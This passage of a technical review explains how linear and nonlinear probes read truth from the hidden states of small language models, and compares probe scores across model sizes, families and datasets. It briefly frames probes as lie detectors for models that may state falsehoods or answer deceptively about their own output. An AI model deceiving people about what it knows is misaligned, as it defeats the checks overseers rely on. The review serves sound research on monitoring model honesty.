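# Limits of probing small language models for truthfulness and other semantic properties

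## What is a probe, and what would show that a model encodes truth?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's internal activity as the model processes that text. Researchers train the probe on examples and leave the language model unchanged. The property can be grammatical, such as whether a noun is plural, or more abstract, such as whether a statement is true. Truth has drawn attention because language models write falsehoods as fluently as facts, and when a model is asked whether it has just written a falsehood, its answer can be false too. A probe that could tell from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true would provide a separate check.

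Much of the work on truth probes has been done on models with 7 billion or more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It is less clear whether the same methods work on small models, defined here as those with fewer than about 4 billion parameters, and what success or failure would show about these models.

### From a sentence to a hidden state

The models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and turn each token into a vector, or list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, an attention mechanism moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a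 probability for every token that might come next.

A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write it as $h_i^{(j)} \in \mathbb{R}^d$, where $i$ is the token's position, $j$ is the layer (0 for the vectors before the first layer) and $d$ is the vector's length. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and vectors of 1,536 numbers, according to the survey *Small Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024). If each word and the full stop take one token, "The city of Paris is in France." gives 8 × 29 = 232 hidden states, including those at layer 0, and a truth probe usually gets one of them.

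Researchers probe the hidden state at the last token because information flows only forwards, so the state over an early word contains nothing about the words after it. The last token can be either the last word or the full stop, and the choice can affect the result. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found little difference between the two in a model with about 30 billion parameters and used the last word. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured both on six models. At the last word, true and false sentences were on average slightly separable at layer 0, before the model had computed anything, because the word itself differs between them. This leak disappears when the sentence ends with a full stop and the probe reads the state there. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) questions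 whether to use the last token at all. In "Boston is in the US.", the word "US" already determines whether the sentence is true, and there is no guarantee that the model carries that result on to the full stop.

### Fitting a probe

The researcher first needs statements labeled 1 for true and 0 for false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built one such set from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true and one false statement per city. They sampled the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a country name such as "China" is little help in telling whether a statement is true. Vicidomini uses minimal pairs, a true and a false sentence that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet".

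The model then processes every statement, and the researcher saves the hidden state at the chosen token and layer. Bao and colleagues pick the layer where the variance between the true and false groups is largest relative to the variance within each group. Vicidomini picks the layer with the best score using only the training data, since the best of 29 layers will score well partly by luck.

Researchers hold out part of the data to test the probe. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the other 20%, while Bao and colleagues use 70% and 30%. Vicidomini rotates which part is held out and keeps the two sentences of a minimal pair together, because they share a topic and training on one could help the probe classify the other.

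What remains is the form of the probe. The commonest is logistic regression:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\,y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\,\right]$$

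over $M$ statements with labels $y_i$, a loss that punishes confident mistakes most. The vector $w$ is then a candidate truth direction, a direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives a typical current recipe: subtract the average hidden state, drop $b$, and run 1,000 training steps with a mild penalty on large weights.

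The difference-of-means probe (Marks and Tegmark call it mass-mean) needs no optimisation at all. Its direction runs from the average false state to the average true one:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

with the states centred beforehand. Marks and Tegmark's case for it goes as follows. Suppose truth lies along one direction and some unrelated feature lies along another, not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression tilts its own direction to cancel the interference, which is good for classification but misleading about where truth lies. The difference of means avoids this tilt. When the test statements are of the same kind as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark put the tilt back in by using $\sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states around their own group's average. They prove that this version finds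 the same direction as logistic regression when both groups follow normal distributions with equal covariance.

Both of these are linear probes. A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer of its own, which lets its boundary between true and false bend:

$$p(h) = \sigma\big(v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + c) + b\big)$$

Here $W$ is a matrix, $v$ and $c$ are vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced the best-known example for truth in 2023. It has three such layers, with 256, 128 and 64 units. On a hidden state from Qwen2.5-1.5B, it would have about 435,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 1,537 for logistic regression. The extra capacity does not always improve results. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four types of probe and found that the neural network performed worse than logistic regression.

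Contrast-consistent search (CCS) does without truth labels. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values, usually a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and fits a probe that minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

where $p(x)$ is the probe's output for the hidden state of $x$. The first term pushes the two outputs to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Nothing in the formula fixes which side is true, so somebody has to settle the sign afterwards. Nothing in it mentions truth either, and any other property that holds of exactly one sentence in each pair would satisfy it just as well.

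### A probe worked by hand

If hidden states had two coordinates instead of 1,536, two true statements might have the states (2, 1) and (3, 0), and two false ones (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The true states average (2.5, 0.5) and the false states average (−0.5, 0.5), so the difference-of-means direction is (3, 0) and the second coordinate has no effect. The midpoint between the averages is (1, 0.5), so the probe classifies a statement as true if its first coordinate is above 1 and false if it is below 1.

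The probe classifies all four statements correctly. After centring, their scores are 3, 6, −3 and −6, which $\sigma$ converts to about 0.95, 0.998, 0.05 and 0.002. (The covariance correction would only lengthen the direction vector, to (12, 0), because the scatter within each group happens to be equal in both coordinates and uncorrelated overall.) These results aren't evidence yet, because the probe has only classified the statements that defined it. It would classify a new false statement at (1.5, 0) as true.

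Researchers often report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose the held-out true statements have first coordinates 2 and 3, and the false ones 2.5 and −1. The probe gets three of the four comparisons right and one wrong (2 against 2.5), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the groups almost perfectly but with the sign reversed.

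Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the probe's threshold. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of every input makes the probe classify everything as true. Its accuracy on a balanced test set then falls to 50%, but its AUROC does not change.

A probe's score also needs a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides one by training a predictor on the wording of the statements alone, without any hidden states. On most truth datasets, with a random split, this predictor does little better than chance.

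### What the label "true" may stand for

A truth probe learns to predict labels that people or databases supplied, and several properties could explain its accuracy. Marks and Tegmark use "truth" only for the truth or falsehood of factual statements, such as the false statement "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They exclude correct answers to questions, honesty in expressing opinions, and obedience to an instruction such as "answer this question incorrectly".

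What a model asserts can differ from what it has learned, because training can push it towards answers that users like, and it may hold a fact without producing it when prompted. Vicidomini measures a know-rate, the share of tested facts that a model completes correctly when it continues the sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed 64 of 200 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual claims. This is a lower bound, since the model may know a fact and still continue the sentence another way. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the labels match what a small model has learned.

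Common belief is harder to separate from truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that coincide with truth on any practical dataset, such as "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Better data can rule out some of these, but researchers can safely label only statements whose answers are settled, and most settled answers are commonly believed. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own data has this problem.

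Marks and Tegmark partly address the possibility that truth probes only track how probable a text is. In their statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model assigns to a statement. For the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63, since the model rates "France" as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that tracked only probability would go wrong on these negated statements. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings, and these did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth are negatively correlated. This is fairly good evidence that, in models of this size, truth probes detect more than plausibility.

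### Does a model have beliefs to find?

Even a probe that predicts every label correctly may not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what he believes.

Levinstein and Herrmann think that a language model could have beliefs even if it only predicts the next token. Some critics disagree, but Levinstein and Herrmann think they confuse a goal with the means to it. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, a system trained to predict text might do better if it kept track of what is true. This argument seems right, but it only removes an objection in principle. It leaves open whether any given model has such beliefs, which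 Levinstein and Herrmann themselves regard as largely an empirical question.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to labeling every statement either true or false. On their account, a statement $\phi$ is true for a model if the model's internal knowledge $K$ supports it strongly enough, $P(\phi \mid K) \geq \zeta$ for some threshold $\zeta$. It is false if $K$ gives enough support to its negation, and otherwise it is neither. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it is neither true nor false for a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau. A probe with only two labels must still call it one or the other, and in tests on 16 models Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that such probes often label statements of this kind with confidence.

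The objection is especially strong for small models. If a model lacks many of the facts in a test, a low score may result from the missing facts and reveal little about how the model represents the facts it has. The experiment behind the objection is less secure than the argument, because its "neither" statements are about invented things ("The city of Staakess is located in Marbate"), and a probe might learn to recognise odd names instead of a lack of support. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say these stand-ins need further validation.

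### Decodable, transferable, used

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four requirements for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. For the study of probes, these requirements reduce to three claims, which papers on truth directions do not always distinguish.

Truth is *decodable* if a probe predicts the labels of held-out statements of the kind it trained on. The hidden state then carries information about truth in the sense that smoke carries information about fire, an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). This alone is a weak claim. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. The wording of a clear factual statement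 already fixes its truth value, so a probe of unlimited power could in principle work from the wording. Decoding is interesting because a simple probe can do it after seeing few examples. Bao and colleagues checked that the language model's training matters. On statements about animals, all their probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 after they replaced the model's parameters with random ones.

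Truth is *transferable* if the probe also works on kinds of statement that it never trained on. This includes coherence (a rephrased statement should get the same verdict and its negation the opposite one) and uniformity (the same way of decoding should work across all subjects). If negated statements in the worked example have true states at (0, 3) and (−1, 2), and false states at (2, 3) and (3, 2), the old probe ranks every false statement above every true one, an AUROC of 0. A fresh probe trained on the negated statements would be perfect, so truth is decodable in both sets even though the old probe does not transfer. Levinstein and Herrmann ran a similar test on real probes with negated sentences, and the probes did badly.

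A probe has to transfer to work as a lie detector, because the useful cases are the ones nobody has labeled. The standard for successful transfer varies. Bao and colleagues accept any AUROC above 0.5, a lenient threshold that a nearly useless probe can meet.

Truth is *used* if the model's later computation depends on the direction the probe found. We can test this by changing the hidden state and observing the output. In the example, adding (3, 0) to the false state (0, 1) gives (3, 1), which lies among the true states. If the model uses the direction, it should now respond as it does to true statements. Marks and Tegmark ran this test with prompts ending in "This statement is:" and measured how much of the gap between false and true statements the shift closed, from 0 for no effect to 1 for the whole gap. They took probes trained on statements about cities and used their directions to shift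 false statements about Spanish words in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The logistic regression direction closed 0.13 of the gap and the difference-of-means direction 0.77, though the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A direction can evidently be good for decoding yet have little effect on the model's output.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report the reverse, a direction that had a sizeable effect on outputs but transferred poorly. Even a clear effect is evidence only about the behaviour tested, here the choice between two words. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that it is easy to check whether a model uses a representation of grammar, because changing a singular subject to a plural should change "is" to "are". For belief, it is hard to predict what should change, because a deceptive answer depends on an accurate record of the truth just as an honest one does.

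The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, whose criteria for representation inform much of this discussion, requires that a state carry information, be used by the model, and be able to misrepresent. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the third condition redundant for truth, since a model that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it as well, on the ground that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a particular task.

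### What counts as a small model

The limit of 4 billion parameters is a convention, and other papers use different limits. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) describes work in which small models have 1 to 30 million parameters and are trained on simple short stories. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets the upper limit at a few hundred million. Lu and colleagues use a range of 100 million to 5 billion and note that it could change as devices gain memory. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets the limit at 7 billion, about the most that ordinary local hardware can run, and *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025) counts a model of 8 billion as small. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) sets no fixed threshold and calls a model small relative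 to the larger model it is compared with.

These differences affect how widely a finding applies. Marks and Tegmark write that small models represent surface features of a text while large ones represent abstractions such as truth, but the smallest model they base this on has 7 billion parameters, well above the limit used here. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, so only those at the lower end count as small here. Vicidomini's main model, with 1.5 billion parameters, is small by this definition.

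Parameter count is also a rough guide to the hidden states a probe reads. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B has fewer parameters than Qwen2.5-1.5B and fewer layers (16 against 28), but its hidden states are wider (2,048 numbers against 1,536). It also completed slightly more of Vicidomini's test facts (36% against 32%), though Vicidomini cautions against comparing these rates across model families, which differ in how they split words and continue sentences. A gap in probe scores between two models may therefore have causes other than size.

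## How accurately can truth be read from models of different sizes?

The simplest way to test for an effect of size is to take several models from one family, train and test a probe on the same kind of statement in each, and compare the scores. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, give a series of this sort for Meta's Llama models. On plain true and false statements, the AUROC was 0.59 for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, 0.94 for the 3B version, 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.98 for the 70B version. ("Instruct" marks a model with further training in following instructions, and a model without that training is a base model.)

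The 0.59 probably does not come from a probe, so these numbers may not be evidence of a threshold between 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Taken at face value, they would mean that truth is nearly unreadable at 1 billion and easy to read at 3 billion, with little improvement in larger models.

### The jump between 1 and 3 billion parameters

The statements come from True-False, a dataset by Azaria and Mitchell that covers six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. Haller and colleagues tried three methods on it. Two are probes on the hidden state at the last token: logistic regression, and the three-layer network that Azaria and Mitchell introduced. The third method, P(True), uses no hidden states. It shows the model six worked examples, then a new statement, and asks whether the statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. If the model gives the two letters the probabilities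 $p_A$ and $p_B$, the score is

$$\frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Haller and colleagues report the four AUROCs in an appendix without naming the method that produced them. In the same appendix, they explain why they left the 1B model out of a comparison of how quickly scores fall as statements are worded more unusually. Its score starts at 0.59 and has little room to fall, so its decline would look misleadingly slow.

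Only P(True) fits this explanation. It declines with a slope of −0.12 for the 1B model and −0.71 for the 3B model. The order is reversed with the nonlinear probe (−0.71 and −0.45), and the slopes are about equal with the linear probe (−0.47 and −0.49). It is hard to see how a probe that started at 0.59 could fall faster than one that started at 0.94, when both have a floor near 0.5. The base version of OLMo 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, also has a nearly flat slope for P(True) (−0.07) but a steep one for the nonlinear probe (−1.45). We would expect this from a model that is bad at answering multiple-choice questions, whatever its hidden states contain. The nonlinear probe reached 0.98 with the 8B model on the best of four datasets, probably True-False, while the series by size gives 0.96 for that model.

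So the jump from 0.59 to 0.94 is most likely in the models' answers. A 1B model may fail to answer a lettered question even if a probe could tell true from false in its hidden states. This is an inference from the slopes. Separate starting scores for the probes on the 1B model could confirm it, but the paper's text doesn't give them.

### Fourteen small models on one test

The broadest comparison of small models is a July 2026 preprint by Vicidomini, an independent researcher. It covers 14 models from six families, all with about 3 billion parameters or fewer. Each model is tested on the same 250 minimal pairs from CounterFact, with the hidden state read at the closing full stop and a fifth of the pairs held out at a time.

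Two linear readings of the hidden state compete in this test. One is a full linear probe, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The other is a single direction that needs almost no labels. For each pair $i$, Vicidomini subtracts the hidden state of the false sentence from that of the true one to get a difference $d_i$, and then finds the unit vector $v$ that maximises

$$\sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2$$

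Swapping "true" and "false" within a pair changes $d_i$ to $-d_i$ but does not change the square. Finding the direction therefore requires knowing which sentences are paired, but not which of them is true. The method uses labels only to decide which end of the direction counts as true, choose the layer and score the result.

To check that choosing the best layer did not create the result, Vicidomini randomly swapped the labels within pairs 200 times and repeated the whole procedure each time, including the choice of layer. On 45 pairs about common facts, the best layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.938 with the real labels. With random labels, the best layer averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in only 5% of runs.

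The table lists the 14 models by nominal size. The attention output column gives results for the single-direction method applied to what the attention mechanism adds to the hidden state at the chosen layer, before the layer's neural network adds its output.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Single direction | Single direction, attention output | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.785 | 0.762 |
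| OLMo-2-1B | 1 | 0.616 | 0.674 | 0.644 |
| Granite-1B | 1 (0.4 active per token) | 0.662 | 0.821 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 0.690 | 0.821 | 0.831 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 | 0.748 | 0.849 | 0.831 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 0.792 | 0.845 | 0.854 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 0.777 | 0.895 | 0.875 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 2 | 0.876 | 0.898 | 0.883 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 | 0.694 | 0.822 | 0.759 |
| Granite-3B | 3 (0.8 active per token) | 0.682 | 0.822 | 0.832 |
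| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 3 | 0.790 | 0.850 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3 | 0.844 | 0.865 | 0.883 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 0.785 | 0.887 | 0.903 |

A linear probe does better than chance on every model, including the one with half a billion parameters. With 250 true and 250 false statements, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the gap between Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version could be sampling error. The gap between OLMo-2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, almost 0.19, is far too large to be explained that way.

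A linear method could probably score higher than the full probe does. In eight of the 14 models, the single direction on the attention output beats the full probe on the hidden state, most clearly in Phi-2 (0.822 against 0.759). One likely reason is that the full probe fits between 896 and 3,072 weights to about 400 training statements, so it can easily overfit. Another is that Vicidomini picks the layer where the single direction works best, and the full probe might do better at a different one. Some of the apparent difference between families may therefore come from the method, although OLMo-2-1B scores lowest in every column.

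The best layer was always between 36% and 63% of the way through the model, but its position did not vary consistently with model size. It was the 10th of 28 layers in Llama-3.2-3B and the 20th of 32 in Granite-3B. A researcher who reuses a layer number from another model could easily underestimate what a small model encodes.

Vicidomini reports that an earlier version of this table took the Qwen2.5-1.5B row from a different mix of datasets, and that all rows now come from a single command. Nobody else has replicated the table yet.

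### Two scores for Llama-3.2-1B

The full probe scores 0.831 on Llama-3.2-1B, while Haller and colleagues report 0.59. If the 0.59 comes from P(True), the two results are compatible, because the probe uses the model's hidden states and P(True) uses its answers. If the 0.59 also comes from a probe, some difference between the two experiments must explain the gap of 0.24.

Vicidomini tested the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, while Haller and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version. In the two pairs where Vicidomini tested both versions, the full probe scored almost the same on each, with 0.882 and 0.883 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.875 and 0.883 for Gemma-2-2B. Instruction tuning could affect Llama-3.2-1B differently, but to explain the different results it would have to lower the score by much more than the small changes seen in these two models.

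The difference in difficulty between the datasets should produce the opposite pattern. CounterFact includes many obscure facts, such as the native language of a minor historical figure, while True-False consists mostly of simple statements with implausible false versions. A model that reaches 0.831 on CounterFact should therefore score higher on True-False.

The handling of paired statements might explain a little. Vicidomini keeps pairs together, but Haller and colleagues assign statements to folds at random, so a probe can be trained on a true statement about hydrogen and tested on a false one. If it has learned to associate hydrogen with "true", it will get the false statement wrong. But the larger models were tested with the same procedure and did very well.

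Token position is an unlikely cause of the gap, because both experiments read the last token. The choice of layer is also an unlikely cause. Haller and colleagues tried only four layers of the 1B model (4, 8, 12 and the last), but these include layer 8, where Vicidomini found the best score. The remaining candidate is the fitting procedure. Haller and colleagues trained for five passes over the data with a fairly high learning rate and no penalty on large weights, which could suit some models badly. None of this convincingly explains the gap, which is another reason to think that the 0.59 describes the model's answers. Running both probes on both versions of the model, with both datasets, would settle the question with little compute.

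### From 3 to 14 billion parameters

If the accuracy with which truth can be read kept rising steeply with model size, it should be much higher for models with 7 billion parameters or more than for those with 3 billion. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models, of which only the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B are small by the definition used here. The others have between 7 and 15 billion parameters. The test datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, with about 7,000 to 8,500 statements each. About half the statements are negated, and many are about invented things and labelled "neither".

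Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add conformal prediction to two-label probes so that they can also output "neither". This method uses a separate set of labeled statements to determine which labels are compatible with a given score. The probe outputs a label if it is the only compatible one, and "neither" otherwise. They measure success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every label is right and about 0 for guessing.

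These numbers cannot be compared directly with AUROCs. Suppose a probe classifies every true and false statement correctly but labels half of the "neither" statements true and the other half false. Given the make-up of the three datasets, its coefficient would be only 0.66 for cities, 0.77 for medicines and 0.51 for words. The table compares these values with the base models' results using supervised PCA, a linear probe that uses directions of variation related to the labels.

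| Dataset | No true–false errors, all "neither" statements missed | Llama-3.2-3B | Six larger base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| Medical Indications | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.58 to 0.63 |
| Word Definitions | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.41 to 0.43 |

The small model is slightly behind on cities, level with the weakest larger models on medicines, and in the middle of the group on words. The largest of these base models, Qwen2.5-14B, comes first only on medicines. Above 3 billion parameters, size seems to matter much less than the subject of the statements.

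Instruction-tuned models did not consistently score higher than their base versions. With a probe that Lennart Bürger and colleagues designed to separate truth from polarity, tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B scored higher on cities than the base versions (0.80 against 0.67, and 0.78 against 0.58). The tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B scored lower than its base version (0.47 against 0.54) and had the lowest score of all 16 models. A medical version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.95. With supervised PCA, Mistral-7B scored 0.73 both before and after tuning. Tuning may make truth easier to read in larger models with some probes, but one small model can't show whether small models generally lack this benefit.

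All of these scores depend on the researcher knowing where in the sentence to apply the probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also ran the probes on every token and kept the highest-scoring label. With this method, the difference-of-means probe's score on word definitions fell from 0.36 to 0 for the tuned 3B model and from 0.42 to 0 for Llama-3.1-8B. This weakness matters for anyone who hopes to run a probe over ordinary text, though it is unrelated to model size.

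Probe accuracy can differ widely between model families at the same size. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B, two older Meta models that are too large to count as small here. The experiment trains a probe on five topics and tests it on a sixth, which is somewhat harder than classifying held-out statements on topics the probe was trained on. At the best layer, average accuracy was 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and 0.71 for OPT-6.7B, within 0.002 of the original results.

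Azaria and Mitchell also trained their probe on BERT, a 2018 Google model with at most 340 million parameters. Servedio and colleagues repeated this experiment and got an average accuracy of 0.54, barely above chance. This is one of the few results for a model below half a billion parameters. But BERT differs from the other models in more than size, so the result doesn't show that truth probes fail on all models this small. BERT was trained to fill in missing words rather than continue a text, and on far less data than current small models.

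### Easy and hard statements

The choice of statements can change a score as much as the choice of model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full linear probe in Vicidomini scores 0.989 on the 45 pairs of common facts, 0.854 on CounterFact, and 0.841 on a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The 0.135 drop from common facts to CounterFact is larger than the gain from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-3B, which has six times as many parameters.

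Haller and colleagues found an even wider range in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They turned MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in dozens of subjects, into question–answer pairs and ran the nonlinear probe on each subject. Its AUROC ranged from 0.52 for college mathematics to 0.91 for marketing. The model itself answered 33% of the mathematics questions and 90% of the marketing questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. All three methods score at least 0.96 on True-False with this model, so someone who tested only college mathematics could wrongly conclude that truth can't be read from it.

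High scores on True-False may be partly due to easy material. Servedio and colleagues point out that its false statements come from random substitution, which produces sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They also object that the dataset doesn't account for what the model has learned, and that some of its questions have far fewer possible answers than others. For example, a chemical element can be a solid, a liquid or a gas, while a city can be in any of many countries.

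Their remedy uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

Servedio and colleagues create false versions of each true statement by putting every other value from the dataset into the same template. They use the model under study to compute each version's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, and are more likely to choose false versions with lower perplexity. If the true version is not among those with the lowest perplexity, they drop the fact, assuming the model has not learned it. The resulting false statements are mistakes the model might plausibly make.

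Servedio and colleagues also built a set of statements that the models produced in answer to questions, which is closer to how people would use a lie detector. They conclude that their results only partly support the earlier findings, and that reading truth from model-generated statements remains difficult.

Azaria and Mitchell's own data already suggested this. They had OPT-6.7B write 245 sentences and asked people to check them. When Servedio and colleagues repeated the test, the probe's accuracy was 0.64 and its AUROC was 0.77. Much of the shortfall in accuracy came from the threshold, which worked best near 0.9 instead of 0.5. Choosing the threshold on other labeled sentences raised accuracy to 0.73. The best layer also changed, from the middle of the model to the end. The middle layer's AUROC on the model's own sentences was only 0.68.

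The experiments on small models described here all use statements from templates, benchmarks or hand-written lists. The scores of 0.762 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.903 for Llama-3.2-3B are therefore probably too high for text that these models write themselves, but whether the drop would be larger or smaller than in OPT-6.7B is unknown.

### Threshold, slope or family?

The case for a threshold rests almost entirely on the score of 0.59 for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. In the table of 14 models, the same step from 1B to 3B raises the score from 0.831 to 0.903, which is a clear gain but does not suggest that a new ability emerges. Qwen2.5-0.5B also scores well above chance, at 0.762. If there is a threshold for simple factual statements, it is probably below half a billion parameters, where BERT is the only data point.

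Within model families, larger models tend to score higher. The Qwen2.5 base models rise from 0.762 at 0.5B to 0.854 at 1.5B and 0.882 at 3B, with smaller gains as they grow. Granite-3B scores only 0.026 higher than Granite-1B, a difference that could be chance. Across all 14 models, a straight line fitted to the full-probe scores against the logarithm of nominal size rises by about 0.045 for each doubling. The line accounts for only about 30% of the variance, and five of the 14 points are versions of Qwen2.5, so these figures are rough.

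Most of the remaining variation is between models of similar size. Scores range from 0.644 to 0.831 at about 1 billion parameters, and from 0.759 to 0.903 at about 3 billion. Qwen2.5-0.5B does as well as Phi-2, which has more than five times as many parameters. The differences are smaller in the attention-output column, where every model except OLMo-2-1B scores between 0.785 and 0.898, but size doesn't predict scores any better there. Gemma-2-2B scores higher than every 3B model.

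This evidence suggests that accuracy changes modestly with size within a model family and differs more between families. It comes mostly from one unreplicated preprint and from older models. None of these studies includes Qwen3 or SmolLM. Haller and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, which is just above the limit for a small model, but their text gives only the slopes for reworded statements. For the linear probe, those slopes are 0.00 on all four datasets, which could mean that the probe is perfectly stable or that it never rose above chance.

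OLMo-2-1B's result is the hardest to explain. Its full-probe score is 0.19 lower than Llama-3.2-1B's, but the two models have the same hidden-state width and number of layers, and their know-rates are close (33% for OLMo and 36% for Llama). Neither size nor a shortage of facts is an obvious cause of the gap.

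## Does a probe trained on one kind of statement work on another?

Nearly all the probe scores so far come from the easy case, where the probe is tested on the same kind of statement it was trained on. The simplest ways to change the test statements are to switch to a new topic or add the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann tried both on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, using Azaria and Mitchell's nonlinear probe.

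The probes generalized fairly well to a new topic. After training on six topics, they correctly classified 69% to 88% of the statements on a seventh, excluding a set about capitals that overlaps heavily with the one about cities. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated statements about science and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and reversed the labels. Accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41% on science and from 72–77% to 43–56% on companies, with five of the six probes scoring below 50%.

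Adding negated statements to the training data helped less than one might expect. New probes trained on all seven topics, including the affirmative versions of the test statements, and on the negated statements from the other dataset reached only 53% to 63% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably found some other feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. The second test was rather harsh, though, because a probe could ignore negation and still fit most of its training data. For the probes tested on science, that data contained 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones.

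CCS, which uses no truth labels, failed in a different way. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes satisfied the method's formula almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the researcher can choose the sign afterwards. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect "not". CCS standardises the affirmative and negated states separately to prevent this, but that did not help here, possibly because these probes had a hidden layer of 100 units. A linear probe could not easily detect "not" after standardising, because both groups would have the same average state and therefore the same average score.

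### The claim that general truth directions appear with scale

These failures occurred in a large model, so small size can't be their cause, but the best-known explanation of such failures involves model size. Marks and Tegmark considered the statements in the earlier experiments confusing, so they wrote simpler ones and ran them through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

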